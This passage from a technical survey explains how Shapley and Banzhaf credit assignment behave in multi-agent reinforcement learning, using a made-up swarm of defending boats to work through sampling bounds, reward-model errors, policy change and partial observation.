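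Without such structure, we can estimate the average over all joining orders from a random sample of them:

1. Put the boats in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Score the empty group, then add the boats one by one and score the group after each addition.
3. Record each boat's marginal contribution, or gain.
4. Repeat with new random orders.
5. Average each boat's gains.

Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many orders are enough. Let X be a boat's gain in one random order. Its average is the boat's true credit φ, and it lies in a range of width R. Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any such quantity and any positive number s, is

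average of exp(s(X − φ)) ≤ exp(s²R²/8)

For m independent orders the bounds multiply, so the corresponding average for the sum of all m deviations is at most exp(ms²R²/8). A positive quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so

P(the estimate is too high by ε or more) ≤ exp(ms²R²/8 − smε)

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4ε/R², where it equals exp(−2mε²/R²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so

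P(the error is ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/R²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk we accept, and solving for m gives

m = R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the team's score runs from 0 to 1 and an extra boat never lowers it, so R = 1. For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, m = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so we need 738 orders. To be 95% confident about all five boats at once, we divide δ by 5 and need 1,060 orders.

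The number of boats affects whether an error of 0.05 is acceptable, even though it doesn't appear in the formula for one agent. If the team scores 1, the average credit is 0.2 with five boats and 0.05 with twenty. Reducing the error to a quarter of its size takes 16 times as many orders.

The bound also allows for the worst possible spread of gains. If a boat's gains have a standard deviation of 0.1, which we can check from the sample, about 16 orders usually bring the error below 0.05.

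These figures assume that we know each group's score exactly. Suppose instead that a run scores 1 if the island holds and 0 if it falls, and we use one new run for each group in each order. A gain can now be −1, 0 or 1, so R = 2 and we need 2,952 orders. Applying the same inequality to a full table, with the same number of runs for every group, gives this comparison:

| Boats | Runs to score every group | Runs to sample joining orders |
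|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,056 | 17,712 |
| 10 | 35,840 | 32,472 |
| 20 | 8.4 million | 61,992 |

For five boats, sampling takes more than three times as much computation as running every group. It takes about the same amount for ten boats and far less for twenty.

Using each order backwards as well as forwards is a simple way to improve the estimate. Any boat that joins before boat A in one direction joins after it in the other, so averaged over the two, A gets exactly half the dividend of each pair it belongs to. One order and its reverse therefore give exact credits when only single boats and pairs have dividends, and only larger groups cause random error. *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists this kind of pairing among the standard ways to reduce sampling error.

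*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the successive actions in one run, rather than the agents, as the players. A run of 300 steps has 2³⁰⁰ sets of actions, which is too many to score, so the algorithm samples some of them and simulates what would have happened otherwise.

### What sampling does to the axioms

Wang and colleagues object in *Shapley Meets DCOP* that sampling violates efficiency and fairness. Whether it does depends on how we sample.

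If we use the same joining orders for every boat, efficiency holds exactly for any number of orders, because the gains in each order add up to the required total. The dummy axiom also holds exactly, because a boat that adds nothing has a gain of zero in every position. Additivity holds if we use the same orders for both games and for their sum.

When orders are sampled, symmetry holds only on average. In the three-boat game, sampling only the order A, B, C gives credits of 2, 0 and 2. They add up to the correct total of 4, but A and B should have equal credit. Sampling more orders shrinks the gap but may not close it.

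If each boat has its own sample, efficiency is no longer exact either. Suppose we draw A, B, C for boat A, then C, A, B for boat B, and A, B, C again for boat C. The gains are 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7. We could subtract 1 from each to get back to the team's total of 4, but a boat that added nothing would then get −1, which breaks the dummy axiom.

Even with shared orders, noisy runs can make the estimates violate the dummy axiom. A boat that contributes nothing can get a nonzero gain because the run with it was luckier or unluckier than the run without it. Starting both runs from the same random seed prevents this if the boat has no effect on anything.

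### Learning the value of a group

Training usually needs a credit for every agent at every step, and running separate episodes for each step would take far too long. Since 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate group values, which makes it possible to score a group with one pass through a network. The experiments described here date from 2019 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, because they used the standard algorithms of their time for comparison.

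*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the SQDDPG algorithm. Each agent has a network that estimates its marginal contribution to a group of agents. The network takes in the state and every agent's action, with zeros in place of the actions of agents outside the group. The algorithm samples orders in which the agents could join the team and averages the network's outputs to get each agent's credit. It trains the networks so that the agents' credits add up to the team's reward plus the discounted sum of their credits at the next step.

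This training pushes the credits towards efficiency, but it doesn't determine how to divide the total. If one agent's network adds 1 to every output and another's subtracts 1, neither the total nor the training error changes, so a null agent can get credit. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by SQDDPG's first author (Wang, 2024), lists the direct approximation of marginal contributions as a limitation and proposes another algorithm to address it.

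SQDDPG did well on small tasks. When three agents had to spread out over three targets, it learned faster than four other algorithms, and sampling one order per step gave nearly the same final result as sampling more. In a simulated road junction with up to 20 cars, it avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for the best rival. The evidence that its credits were fair is weaker. In a chase with three predators, the correlation between a predator's credit and the inverse of its distance to the prey was 0.32. This was higher than for any rival, but a distant predator can also deserve credit for blocking an escape route.

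Li and colleagues value groups with a single critic, which takes every agent's observation and action as input. For agents outside the group, they replace the action with a list of zeros but keep the observation. The critic learns only from real combined actions. If each action is encoded as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as is common when there are a few fixed choices, a list of only zeros matches no action, so the critic's training included no such input.

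They drew five random groups for each agent at each step and accepted the small violations of efficiency and symmetry that result. On the smallest map, which has three agents, this takes up to 30 passes through the critic. Only eight groups exist there, and scoring all of them would give exact credits for the critic's values. They describe the groups only as random, but the probability of drawing each group determines which value is estimated. Drawing every group with equal probability would estimate the Banzhaf value. To estimate the Shapley value, we have to choose the group's size first, with each size equally likely, and then its members.

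They tested the method on six StarCraft II battles:

| Battle | Li and colleagues | Best rival | SQDDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 3 | 99% | 100% | 65% |
| 8 against 8, one type of unit | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| 5 against 5 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 9 against 9 | 60% | 90% | 2% |
| 8 against 8, two types of unit | 90% | 80% | 1% |
| 8 against 9 | 20% | 5% | 0% |

The method did best in the two battles that depended most on units protecting each other. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result in the nine-a-side battle to one especially dangerous enemy, which every unit should attack first, so cooperation matters less. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

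### Predicting what would happen

Chai, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Credit for Multi-Agent Cooperation via Model-based Counterfactual Imagination* that critics are accurate only for behaviour close to that of the current policies. A group with several agents missing can be far outside that range. Model-based methods instead learn to predict what the environment will do next and use the predictions to value each group.

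Han, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control*, treated each joint of a simulated robot as an agent. One network takes in the state and all the joints' actions and predicts the next state. A second predicts the reward from the same inputs, and a third estimates the future return from the predicted state. To value a group, they set the absent joints' actions to zero and calculate

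v(S) = predicted reward + discount factor × estimated value of the predicted next state

Han and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional cheetah and a three-dimensional ant, both rewarded for moving forward. On both robots, it did better than either taking group values straight from a critic or giving all the joints the same training signal. The ant reached a reward of 1,000 in about 50 rounds of training with Banzhaf credits, compared with about 150 with the shared signal. Sampling one group per agent per step worked almost as well as sampling five. They suggest this is because the errors average out over millions of training steps.

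Banzhaf credits matched Shapley credits on the cheetah, beat them on the ant and varied least between training runs. One possible reason is that they weight all groups equally, which makes them less sensitive to noise. If the errors in the groups' scores are independent and the same size, a Banzhaf credit in a team of five has 59% of the variance of a Shapley credit. Real prediction errors are probably not independent, because the same network produces all the scores.

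Chai and colleagues use a model that predicts several steps ahead. From all the agents' observations and actions, it predicts the state, the team's reward and whether the episode ends. It simulates one future from the team's real actions and another in which one agent first takes a default action and then everyone follows their usual policies. The difference between the two futures gives that agent's leave-one-out credit.

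Predicting further ahead improved the results up to eight steps, but beyond that they got worse because prediction errors accumulate. After 200,000 training steps, the full method won 60% of battles on the eight-a-side StarCraft map with two types of unit, while no other method won more than 17% with the same amount of training. Much of that advantage may come from the predictive model rather than the credits.

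In an experiment with a two-agent robot, performance dropped when a Shapley version replaced leave-one-out credit. One suggested explanation is that taking a default action is not the same as leaving the game, but the leave-one-out credit also uses a default action. Another possible explanation is that, with two agents, the Shapley value averages an agent's leave-one-out credit with the gain from its acting while the other agent takes the default action. The case where the other agent takes the default action may be hard to predict or irrelevant to training. One two-agent task can't settle which explanation is right. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also uses leave-one-out credit, which it presents as an approximation to the Shapley value.

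### Getting more from each sample

More recent work on estimating these values comes mostly from research on explaining predictions and pricing data. In *First-Order Efficiency*, Liu and colleagues show that many estimators that look different have the same structure. Each one uses a simple approximation of the table of scores, called a surrogate, either openly or implicitly. The estimate is the surrogate's exact credit plus a correction from the sampled groups:

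estimated credit = credit in the surrogate + average weighted gap between real and surrogate scores

The surrogate has to be a game whose credits are easy to calculate. A sum of single-agent and pair terms works, because each agent's credit is then its own term plus half of every pair term that includes it. The real scores don't have to follow that form, since the correction accounts for any difference between them and the surrogate's scores.

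But a bad surrogate can increase the error. If we use the single-boat and pair dividends of the three-boat game as the surrogate, the variance of A's sampled gains rises from 1 to 2. In the original game, the loss from crossing paths with B and the gain from completing the team partly cancel, and the surrogate removes only the loss.

Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, therefore chooses the surrogate and the sampling probabilities together to minimise the error. It scores a first batch of groups to make those choices, then draws a second batch for the estimate. In their tests, it had lower error than existing methods for the same number of scored groups. They also prove that, for several common estimators, their error formula becomes accurate once the number of samples reaches n times a power of log n, up to a constant, where n is the number of players, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible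 groups.

*ShaplEIG* uses Bayesian experimental design, which chooses each new group for the information it is likely to provide. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies games with very many datasets as players, where the exact value is close to a simpler main term that some sampling methods estimate directly. This approximation is little help with five boats because it relies on having many players.

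EASE assumes that scoring a group gives its exact value. For the boats, each score includes random variation from the simulation and errors from the reward model. More runs reduce the random variation, but a better estimator can't correct a reward model that overvalues groups of three.

### Choosing a method by team size

| Team | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 agents | Score every group |
| More than 10, with scores that come from single agents and pairs | Use half of each pair dividend |
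| More than 10, each affecting only a few others | Score each agent's local groups |
| More than 10, with no known structure | Sample shared joining orders and their reverses |
| Any size, with credits needed at every step | Learn a critic or a predictive model, then score all groups in a small team and sample them in a large one |

The boundary at ten comes from the worst-case comparison above, so a designer whose sampled gains vary little could switch to sampling below ten. Scoring a few larger groups is worthwhile before relying on pair dividends, because it shows whether the single and pair terms predict those groups' scores.

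For Kim and colleagues' five boats, the reward model scores each run once, at the end, so the designer needs credits only for whole runs and can score all 32 groups of boats. Scoring every group ten times during the 10 million steps of fine-tuning, with 100 runs per group each time, would take up to 9.6 million extra steps and roughly double the simulation time.

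## What learned rewards and changing policies do to each axiom

If we score all 32 groups of boats, we can compute exact Shapley credits, which satisfy all four axioms for those scores. But the scores come from a reward model, and the designer wants the axioms to hold for the evaluator's real judgement of each group. They may not hold for those judgements even when we compute the credits exactly. Hidden information complicates the analysis in both cases, so we assume for now that every boat sees the full state.

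We can write the learned score of a group S as the evaluator's score plus an error, u(S) = v(S) + e(S). By additivity,

φᵢ(u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(e)

Each boat therefore gets the credit it should have, plus a Shapley share of the reward model's errors.

### Efficiency

The credits always add up to u(N) − u(∅), so their total is wrong by e(N) − e(∅). Errors in the other groups' scores shift credit between boats without changing the total. The earlier three-boat game, with true credits of 2, 2 and 0, shows both effects.

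| Error in the learned table | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Full team scored 3 points too high | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| A and B together scored 3 points too high | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Every pair scored 3 points too high | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

When the model overrates only the pair AB, all three credits are wrong, but they still add up to the correct total. When it overrates every pair, the credits are correct even though the table is wrong. The table then gives A and B a score of 5 as a pair and 4 with C, so a designer who used it to decide which boats to send would leave C behind, although C really raises the score from 2 to 4. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more players, we can change any table so that every Shapley credit stays the same but a different order of adding the players becomes the best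 one. Correct credits are therefore not evidence that the individual scores are correct.

All this assumes that the evaluator has a definite score in mind for each group, but some evaluators can only put results in order. If such an evaluator always picks the better of two runs, the comparisons show the order of the results but not the size of the gaps, so any set of scores with that order fits equally well. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that changing the scores in this way changes the credits. In the three-boat game, the full team has the highest score, 4. Changing it to 3 or 10 keeps all the groups in the same order, but C's credit becomes −0.33 or 2, respectively. Efficiency holds both times, though the credits add up to different totals. Leave-one-out credits also change in size, but they rank the boats in the same order,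 because that ranking depends only on the order of the scores with one boat missing.

### The dummy axiom

Suppose that C adds nothing to any group in the evaluator's table, and that the reward model's errors on the eight scores are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. C's learned credit is

⅓[u(C) − u(∅)] + ⅙[u(AC) − u(A)] + ⅙[u(BC) − u(B)] + ⅓[u(ABC) − u(AB)]

Within each bracket the true scores cancel and only errors remain. To get the variance of a weighted sum of independent errors, we square the weights and add. Four of the scores have a weight of 1/3 and four have a weight of 1/6, so

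variance = 4 × (1/9)s² + 4 × (1/36)s² = (5/9)s²

The standard deviation of C's credit is the square root of this variance, 0.745s. The Banzhaf value weights all eight scores by 1/4, for a variance of 8 × (1/16)s² = ½s² and a standard deviation of 0.707s. Leave-one-out credit uses two scores at full weight, so its standard deviation is 1.41s.

If s is half a point and the errors are normally distributed, an idle boat's Shapley credit would fall between −0.73 and 0.73 in 95% of cases, and would be positive half the time. Running the simulator more often averages out random variation between runs but doesn't remove these errors, because a trained reward model's score for a given run has the same error every time.

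The errors are unlikely to be independent, either. An error shared by all groups cancels, but if the model adds a point to every group that includes C, then C's credit is a point too high under any of the three rules. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) shows that when players simply add fixed amounts to a group's score and no error is larger than ξ, each Shapley credit is within 2ξ of the true contribution. The same bound holds for an idle boat in any game, because each of its marginal contributions is the difference between two scores that are each off by at most ξ. Its credit reaches 2ξ only if the model overrates every group with the boat by ξ and underrates every group without it by ξ.

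### Symmetry

Two boats that deserve the same credit will almost never get exactly the same from a learned table. If we subtract B's credit from A's, half of the scores drop out:

credit of A − credit of B = ½[u(A) − u(B)] + ½[u(AC) − u(BC)]

For two equal boats, this leaves four errors with a weight of ½ each. The gap between the boats' credits therefore has a variance of 4 × ¼s² = s² and a standard deviation of s. Banzhaf credits give the same expression for three boats, so switching to them does not improve symmetry in a team this small.

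The design of the reward model can rule out some failures. A graph network that treats the boats as interchangeable points can't give a boat more credit for being first in the list of inputs. It can still give a boat more credit for an irrelevant feature of its track, such as starting on the north side.

### Is the Banzhaf value more robust?

An idle boat's Banzhaf credit has 90% of the variance of its Shapley credit in a team of three and 59% in a team of five, so Banzhaf's advantage grows with the team. Wang and Jia (2022) proved a theorem about this advantage in *Data Banzhaf*, which deals with pricing training data. The players are training examples, and a group's score is the accuracy of a model trained on that group alone. Training involves chance, so the same group gets a different score each time. Across five repeated calculations on a set of images, the average correlation between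 one run's ranking and another's was 0.04 for Shapley credit, 0.86 for Banzhaf and about zero for leave-one-out.

The theorem concerns pairs of players in which one is clearly better. Suppose that A beats B by at least τ points at every group size, averaging over the groups of that size that either could join. The safety margin is the smallest total error that can reverse the ranking of such a pair, where the total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all groups. For a team of n,

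- Banzhaf: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)
- Shapley: τ × (n − 1) / √(sum of 1/C(n − 2, k) for k = 0 to n − 2)
- leave-one-out: τ

Here C(n − 2, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from n − 2. Wang and Jia showed that no semivalue (a rule, like these three, whose weights depend only on group size) has a larger margin than Banzhaf. The smallest error that reverses a ranking is concentrated in the groups with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all groups equally, so it has no such groups.

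Dividing each margin by √(2ⁿ) converts it to a root-mean-square error per group. Any set of errors with a smaller root mean square leaves the pair's ranking unchanged.

| Boats | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35τ | 0.50τ | 0.50τ |
| 5 | 0.18τ | 0.43τ | 0.50τ |
| 10 | 0.03τ | 0.18τ | 0.50τ |
| 20 | 0.001τ | 0.01τ | 0.50τ |

Shapley and Banzhaf tie for three boats, as the symmetry calculation suggested, and are close for five. In the three-boat game, A scores 3 points more than C when each is alone and 1 point more when each is paired with B. So τ is 1, and typical errors below half a point can't reverse the order of A and C.

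The guarantee is for the worst possible arrangement of errors. Wang and Jia list this as a limitation, since real errors may have a known and milder pattern. The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs in which each player is better at some group sizes. They also prove that, for a given total error, Banzhaf credits change least in size. The Banzhaf value still doesn't satisfy efficiency, though, and a stable ranking isn't always accurate. When Wang and Jia used the credits to find mislabelled training examples, Banzhaf beat Shapley on 8 of 13 datasets, but Shapley did better on four, in one case by 0.65 to 0.47 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

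Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, replied that the plain Banzhaf value is not always the most robust. They studied a family of rules in which each of the other players is in the group with probability w. Setting w to 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value and setting it to 1 gives leave-one-out credit. They assume that the noise in a group's score is a product of random factors, one for each player, and that a player's factor depends on whether the player is present. If a is the variance of the factor for an absent player, b the variance for a present one, and c their covariance, then under their criterion the most robust choice is

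w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Plain Banzhaf is best when a equals b. If missing players make the score noisier, for example with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0, then w is 0.75 and larger groups get more weight.

In Li and Yu's tests on 20 datasets, the w that gave the most consistent rankings ranged from 0 to 0.85 and was exactly 0.5 only once. Plain Banzhaf (w = 0.5) still gave more consistent rankings than Shapley on all 20. Li and Yu conclude that no single rule is best everywhere. For boats, the best w under their formula is probably above 0.5, because a reward model trained on full-team runs probably makes larger errors the more boats are missing.

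Robustness to noise also differs from robustness to the choice of score. Diehl and Wilson found that changing how very small groups were scored barely moved Banzhaf rankings but moved Shapley rankings a lot. When they replaced a squared error with its square root, which keeps the models in the same order, the two rules were about equally unstable. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares rankings under two common measures of classifier quality, accuracy and the F1 score. On one credit dataset, the two Shapley rankings largely contradicted each other, with a correlation of −0.47, while the two Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Banzhaf was steadier on seven of the eight datasets, but on the eighth its correlation was 0.40 and Shapley's was 0.67.

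Switching to the Banzhaf value gives up efficiency and adds little protection when there are three to five boats. The case for switching is much stronger with twenty, at least if the designer only needs to rank the boats.

### Additivity

Additivity still holds when rewards are learned, as long as the team stays the same. If separate reward models score two criteria on the same runs, each agent's credits for the two criteria add up exactly to its credit for the summed score, even if the models make errors. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) likewise proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, a fixed policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of the components' expected returns. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

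Tamine and colleagues use this property to show when a change of priorities changes a ranking. They represent each player as a point whose coordinates are its credits for each criterion. For example, boat 1 has credits of 3 for defence and 0 for safety, while boat 2 has 1 for each. If defence has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, boat 1 earns 3w and boat 2 earns 1, so boat 1 ranks first whenever w is greater than 1/3.

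The calculation assumes that the boats behave the same way whatever the weights are. If we retrain the boats for each criterion, the scores for the separate criteria no longer add up to the overall score. Suppose the team has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Staying in the area | Matching attackers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the island | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chase the attackers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
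| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A team trained only to stay in the area scores 4, and a team trained only to match attackers also scores 4, for a total of 8. But a single team can score at most 6 on the two criteria combined. In general, the best value of a sum is never higher than the sum of the best values, and it is lower whenever the criteria require different behaviour. If two boats earn these points only as a pair, the Shapley value gives each boat 2 + 2 = 4 when the criteria are calculated separately and 3 when they are calculated together.

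The theorem still holds, since it covers a game that is the sum of two others. The table for the retrained team isn't the sum of the other two tables, so additivity doesn't apply to it. Someone could easily misapply additivity to Kim and colleagues' swarm, because they fine-tuned a separate set of policies for each of their three rules. Credits measured on those three swarms wouldn't add up to the credits of one swarm trained on all three rules.

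The same problem affects a shortcut in reinforcement learning, in which a separate sub-agent optimises each term of the reward and the designer adds up their value functions. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this sum as a low-fidelity approximation of the true optimum that takes little compute. Each value function is calculated as if all later decisions will be made to optimise its own term, which can't be true for every term at once.

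Even with fixed policies, the evaluator's judgements may not add up across criteria. Suppose the evaluator scores any run with a fault −1, whether it has one fault or two. Boat A leaves its area whenever it is out, and boat B always steers dangerously. If the evaluator judges only area, the team scores −1 and A's Shapley credit is −1, while judging only steering gives the same team score and assigns the −1 to B. If it judges both, A alone, B alone and the two together each score −1. Each boat's credit is then −0.5, half of what the separate judgements gave.

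The evaluator may be right. If one fault is enough to ruin a mission, a second does no further damage, and the joint table describes this correctly. But the designer then has to choose between credits that divide the overall verdict and credits that show each boat's faults in full. The designer can avoid this choice if the evaluator gives numerical scores and is willing to add them together.

### When the policies change

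Training changes the policies that a table of scores describes, so each update makes the credits a little out of date.

In a made-up case, one attacker approaches from the south and a second arrives later from the north. Stopping an attacker takes six hits. Boat B waits in the north and lands three hits before the second attacker gets past, so alone it stops nothing. At first, boat A stops the southern attacker and then returns to its starting point. After some training, A learns to go north after stopping that attacker, and it has time to land three more hits there.

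| Boats taking part | Attackers stopped before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| **A's credit** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **B's credit** | 0 | 0.5 |

B was a dummy before the update but not after it, although its own policy didn't change, because a teammate learned to use what B was doing. If training kept using the old credit of 0, B would have no incentive to stay in the north, and if it left, the team would lose the second attacker again.

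Here the old credits add up to 1 while the new team scores 2, so comparing the totals reveals the problem. But the totals can match even when the credits are wrong. If A had become idle while B learned to stop the southern attacker by itself, the team would still score 1, and the old credits would still add up to 1 but give each boat the credit the other should get.

The obvious remedy is to recalculate the credits often. In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026) did so with three language-model agents that managed a portfolio of cryptocurrencies, each using a different kind of information. At every trading period, the system had a portfolio from each agent, each pair and all three together, and it recalculated exact Shapley credits from the past performance of these portfolios. Pei and colleagues wanted to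 fix, among other faults, weights that become outdated after the market shifts. The problem is the same when the changes come from training instead of the market.

Their system also shows why credits are hard to keep up to date. A few periods of performance are too noisy to rely on, so the system averages past results with weights that shrink by a factor of e every 252 periods. If it has a long history when a sudden change occurs, results from before the change still have 37% of the weight 252 periods later, and 10% after about 580. Making the weights shrink faster would let the credits adapt sooner but would also make them noisier.

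Pei and colleagues also adjust the credits before using them as weights. They set negative credits to zero because the portfolio can't hold negative amounts of an asset, and mix the credits with equal shares to keep the early periods stable. Other adjustments depend on market conditions or temporarily favour an agent that is clearly ahead. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting weights are no longer a pure Shapley allocation. An agent that contributes nothing gets some weight from the equal shares, which violates the dummy axiom, and setting negative credits to zero breaks additivity.

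For the boats, simulation time limits how often we can recalculate the tables. At the batch size that Kim and colleagues list, the 10 million steps of fine-tuning contain 40 rounds of updates. Calculating ten new tables would roughly double the simulation time, and each table would still be used for four rounds. Kim and colleagues also trained the reward model on runs by the original policies, then used it to score the boats as their policies changed, so its errors probably grew during fine-tuning. New tables wouldn't correct those errors without new judgements from the evaluator.

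### A test for each axiom

| Axiom | Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Add up the credits and compare the sum with u(N) − u(∅) | A mistake in the calculation, or sampling error |
| Efficiency | Compare u(N) − u(∅) with new scores from the evaluator | The reward model has the total wrong |
| Dummy | Plant an idle boat that can't affect anything | The reward model gives points for a boat's presence |
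| Symmetry | Give two boats the same policy and swap their places | The reward model tells them apart by something irrelevant |
| Additivity | Ask for separate scores and an overall score for the same recordings | The evaluator's judgements don't add |

The planted boat has to be idle. If its teammates can detect it, they may steer around it, and its credit may then be real. In a simulator we can hide it from the other vessels, stop it from hitting anything, and pass its track only to the reward model. With the same random seed, the runs with and without it are then identical for everyone else, so any difference in score comes from the reward model. We should also check the boat's contribution to each group, because contributions of +1 and −1 can average out to a credit of zero. Repeating the test with the boat in different places distinguishes two faults. An average credit well away from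 zero means the model is biased towards larger or smaller groups, while a wide spread around zero means its scores are noisy. The spread is also a rough guide to the other credits, since a working boat whose credit is smaller than the spread may be contributing nothing.

In the symmetry test, boats 2 and 4 get identical copies of one policy, and we run each starting situation twice, exchanging their positions and headings the second time. We should first check that the policy doesn't take the boat's number as an input, since the boats might then behave differently. Otherwise, the two runs should be the same apart from the boats' numbers, so the boats' credits should swap. If they don't, the reward model is probably using a boat's number or its position in the input. Different credits within a single run don't show that symmetry fails, because one boat may have started in a better place.

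Four recordings are enough for a first test of additivity: one with neither fault, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If the overall scores add, then

score with both + score with neither = score with only the first + score with only the second

An evaluator who gives every faulty run the same failing score produces −1 + 0 = −1 on the left side and −1 − 1 = −2 on the right. If the two sides match but credits from separately trained swarms still don't add up, retraining is probably the cause.

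A credit that passed these tests last week can still be out of date. To check, we can score a few groups again with the current policies and compare the results with the table. The best groups to repeat are the single boats, the groups with one boat missing, the full team and the empty group. In a team of five, there are only 12 of these, and they give the two contributions with the most weight in each boat's credit. These are its contribution when it goes out alone and its contribution when it joins the other four, each with a weight of one fifth.

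## What partial observation does to each axiom

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, a boat detects only the vessels within 1.5 km, so we now drop the assumption that every boat sees the full state. The boats' limited view changes how well each group does, and so changes the game, but the Shapley value divides the new game as exactly as the old one. The division can still go wrong when the estimator (the program that calculates the credits) lacks information, or when the evaluator has different information from the boats. The boat scores below are again made up.

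### What the boats can see

Suppose a scout boat has a long-range sensor but can't stop attackers, while an interceptor can stop them but detects them late. The score is the number of attackers stopped.

| Boats taking part | Score with a radio link | Score without one |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| scout | 0 | 0 |
| interceptor | 1 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 1 |
| **Scout's credit** | 1 | 0 |
| **Interceptor's credit** | 2 | 1 |

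Without the radio, the scout detects just as much but is a null player, so the dummy axiom requires its credit to be zero. A boat earns credit for what it sees only if that changes what some boat does. This can happen without a radio. Kim and colleagues' boats detect the headings of nearby vessels, so an interceptor could learn to turn when the scout turns, which would earn the scout credit. The interceptor must also have learned to use the information. If its policy ignores the radio, the scout gets zero credit for its reports, however good they are.

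Sensors also affect which boats count as symmetric. Suppose two boats have the same hull, motor and policy network, but sensor ranges of 1.5 km and 300 m. If the first stops two attackers alone, the second stops one, and together they stop three, their credits are 2 and 1. Symmetry doesn't require equal credits, because the first boat adds more. A designer who wants to compare the steering alone can rerun the groups with both sensors set to 300 m, but the first boat's credit will then be for a version of it that nobody plans to use.

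### Credits averaged over hidden states

Suppose two boats can score only by working together. In state X they face a large attack and earn 10 points, and in state Y they face a small one and earn 2. The states are equally likely. Each boat's Shapley credit is 5 in state X and 1 in state Y.

The estimator has a separate network for each boat, which predicts that boat's credit from the boat's own observations. Boat 2 can see how large the attack is, so its network predicts 5 in state X and 1 in state Y. Boat 1 can't, so the best prediction its network can make is the average, 3, in both states. The credits add up to 8 in state X, where the team earned 10, and to 4 in state Y, where it earned 2. The sum is wrong in both states, although its average, 6, equals the team's average score.

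*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) surveys games in which a coalition's value depends on an unknown state of the world. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) describes one such model, the Bayesian coalitional game of Ieong and Shoham, which sorts the states into blocks for each player so that the player can't distinguish states in the same block. Boat 1 has one block containing both X and Y, while boat 2 has a separate block for each. Economists call credits ex ante if they are calculated before anyone knows anything, interim if each player knows only its own block, and ex post if everyone knows the state.

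| Credits calculated | Boat 1 in X | Boat 2 in X | Sum in X | Boat 1 in Y | Boat 2 in Y | Sum in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Interim | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ex post | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ex ante credits are an exact Shapley division of the average game, in which the pair scores 6. The ex post credits are an exact division of the game that the boats played. Separate networks learn the interim credits, which don't divide any single game.

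To see this in general, let x be the hidden state, vₓ the table of group scores in that state, and hᵢ everything that agent i has observed and done. The averaged credit is

cᵢ(hᵢ) = sum over x of P(x | hᵢ) × φᵢ(vₓ)

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the scores in the table, so we can average the tables first and divide afterwards:

cᵢ(hᵢ) = φᵢ(average of vₓ, weighted by P(x | hᵢ))

Each agent therefore gets its exact Shapley credit in a game averaged over the states it considers possible. Agents with different information get credits from different games, which affects the axioms as follows.

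- **Additivity survives.** It holds in every state, and averaging with the same probabilities preserves it.
- **A true dummy still gets zero.** If an agent adds nothing to any group in any state, its credit is zero in every state, and so is the average.
- **Efficiency holds only on average.** Averaging cᵢ(hᵢ) over all the observations agent i might have made gives its average credit over all the states. Summed over the agents, these averages equal the average of vₓ(N) − vₓ(∅). In a particular state, the sum can be too high or too low.
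- **Symmetry holds only on average.** Two agents that are symmetric in every state have the same average credit, but in a particular state their credits can differ, as 3 and 5 do in state X.

Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, study games with random group scores. They define an agent's credit as its average over the randomness and prove that this is an ordinary Shapley value of an adjusted game, so all four axioms hold for that game. Their result corresponds to the ex ante row, because every agent's credit is computed from the same probabilities. It doesn't cover cases where agents average over different probabilities.

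In the three-boat game, boat C had zero credit without being a dummy, and hidden states can have the same effect. Suppose a boat always heads north, which adds 2 points if the attack comes from the north and subtracts 2 if it comes from the south. If the two are equally likely and the boat can't tell them apart, its averaged credit is 0 in both states, the same as for a boat that never does anything. A better sensor or a radio link to a scout could make the boat very useful, but this can't be inferred from its credit.

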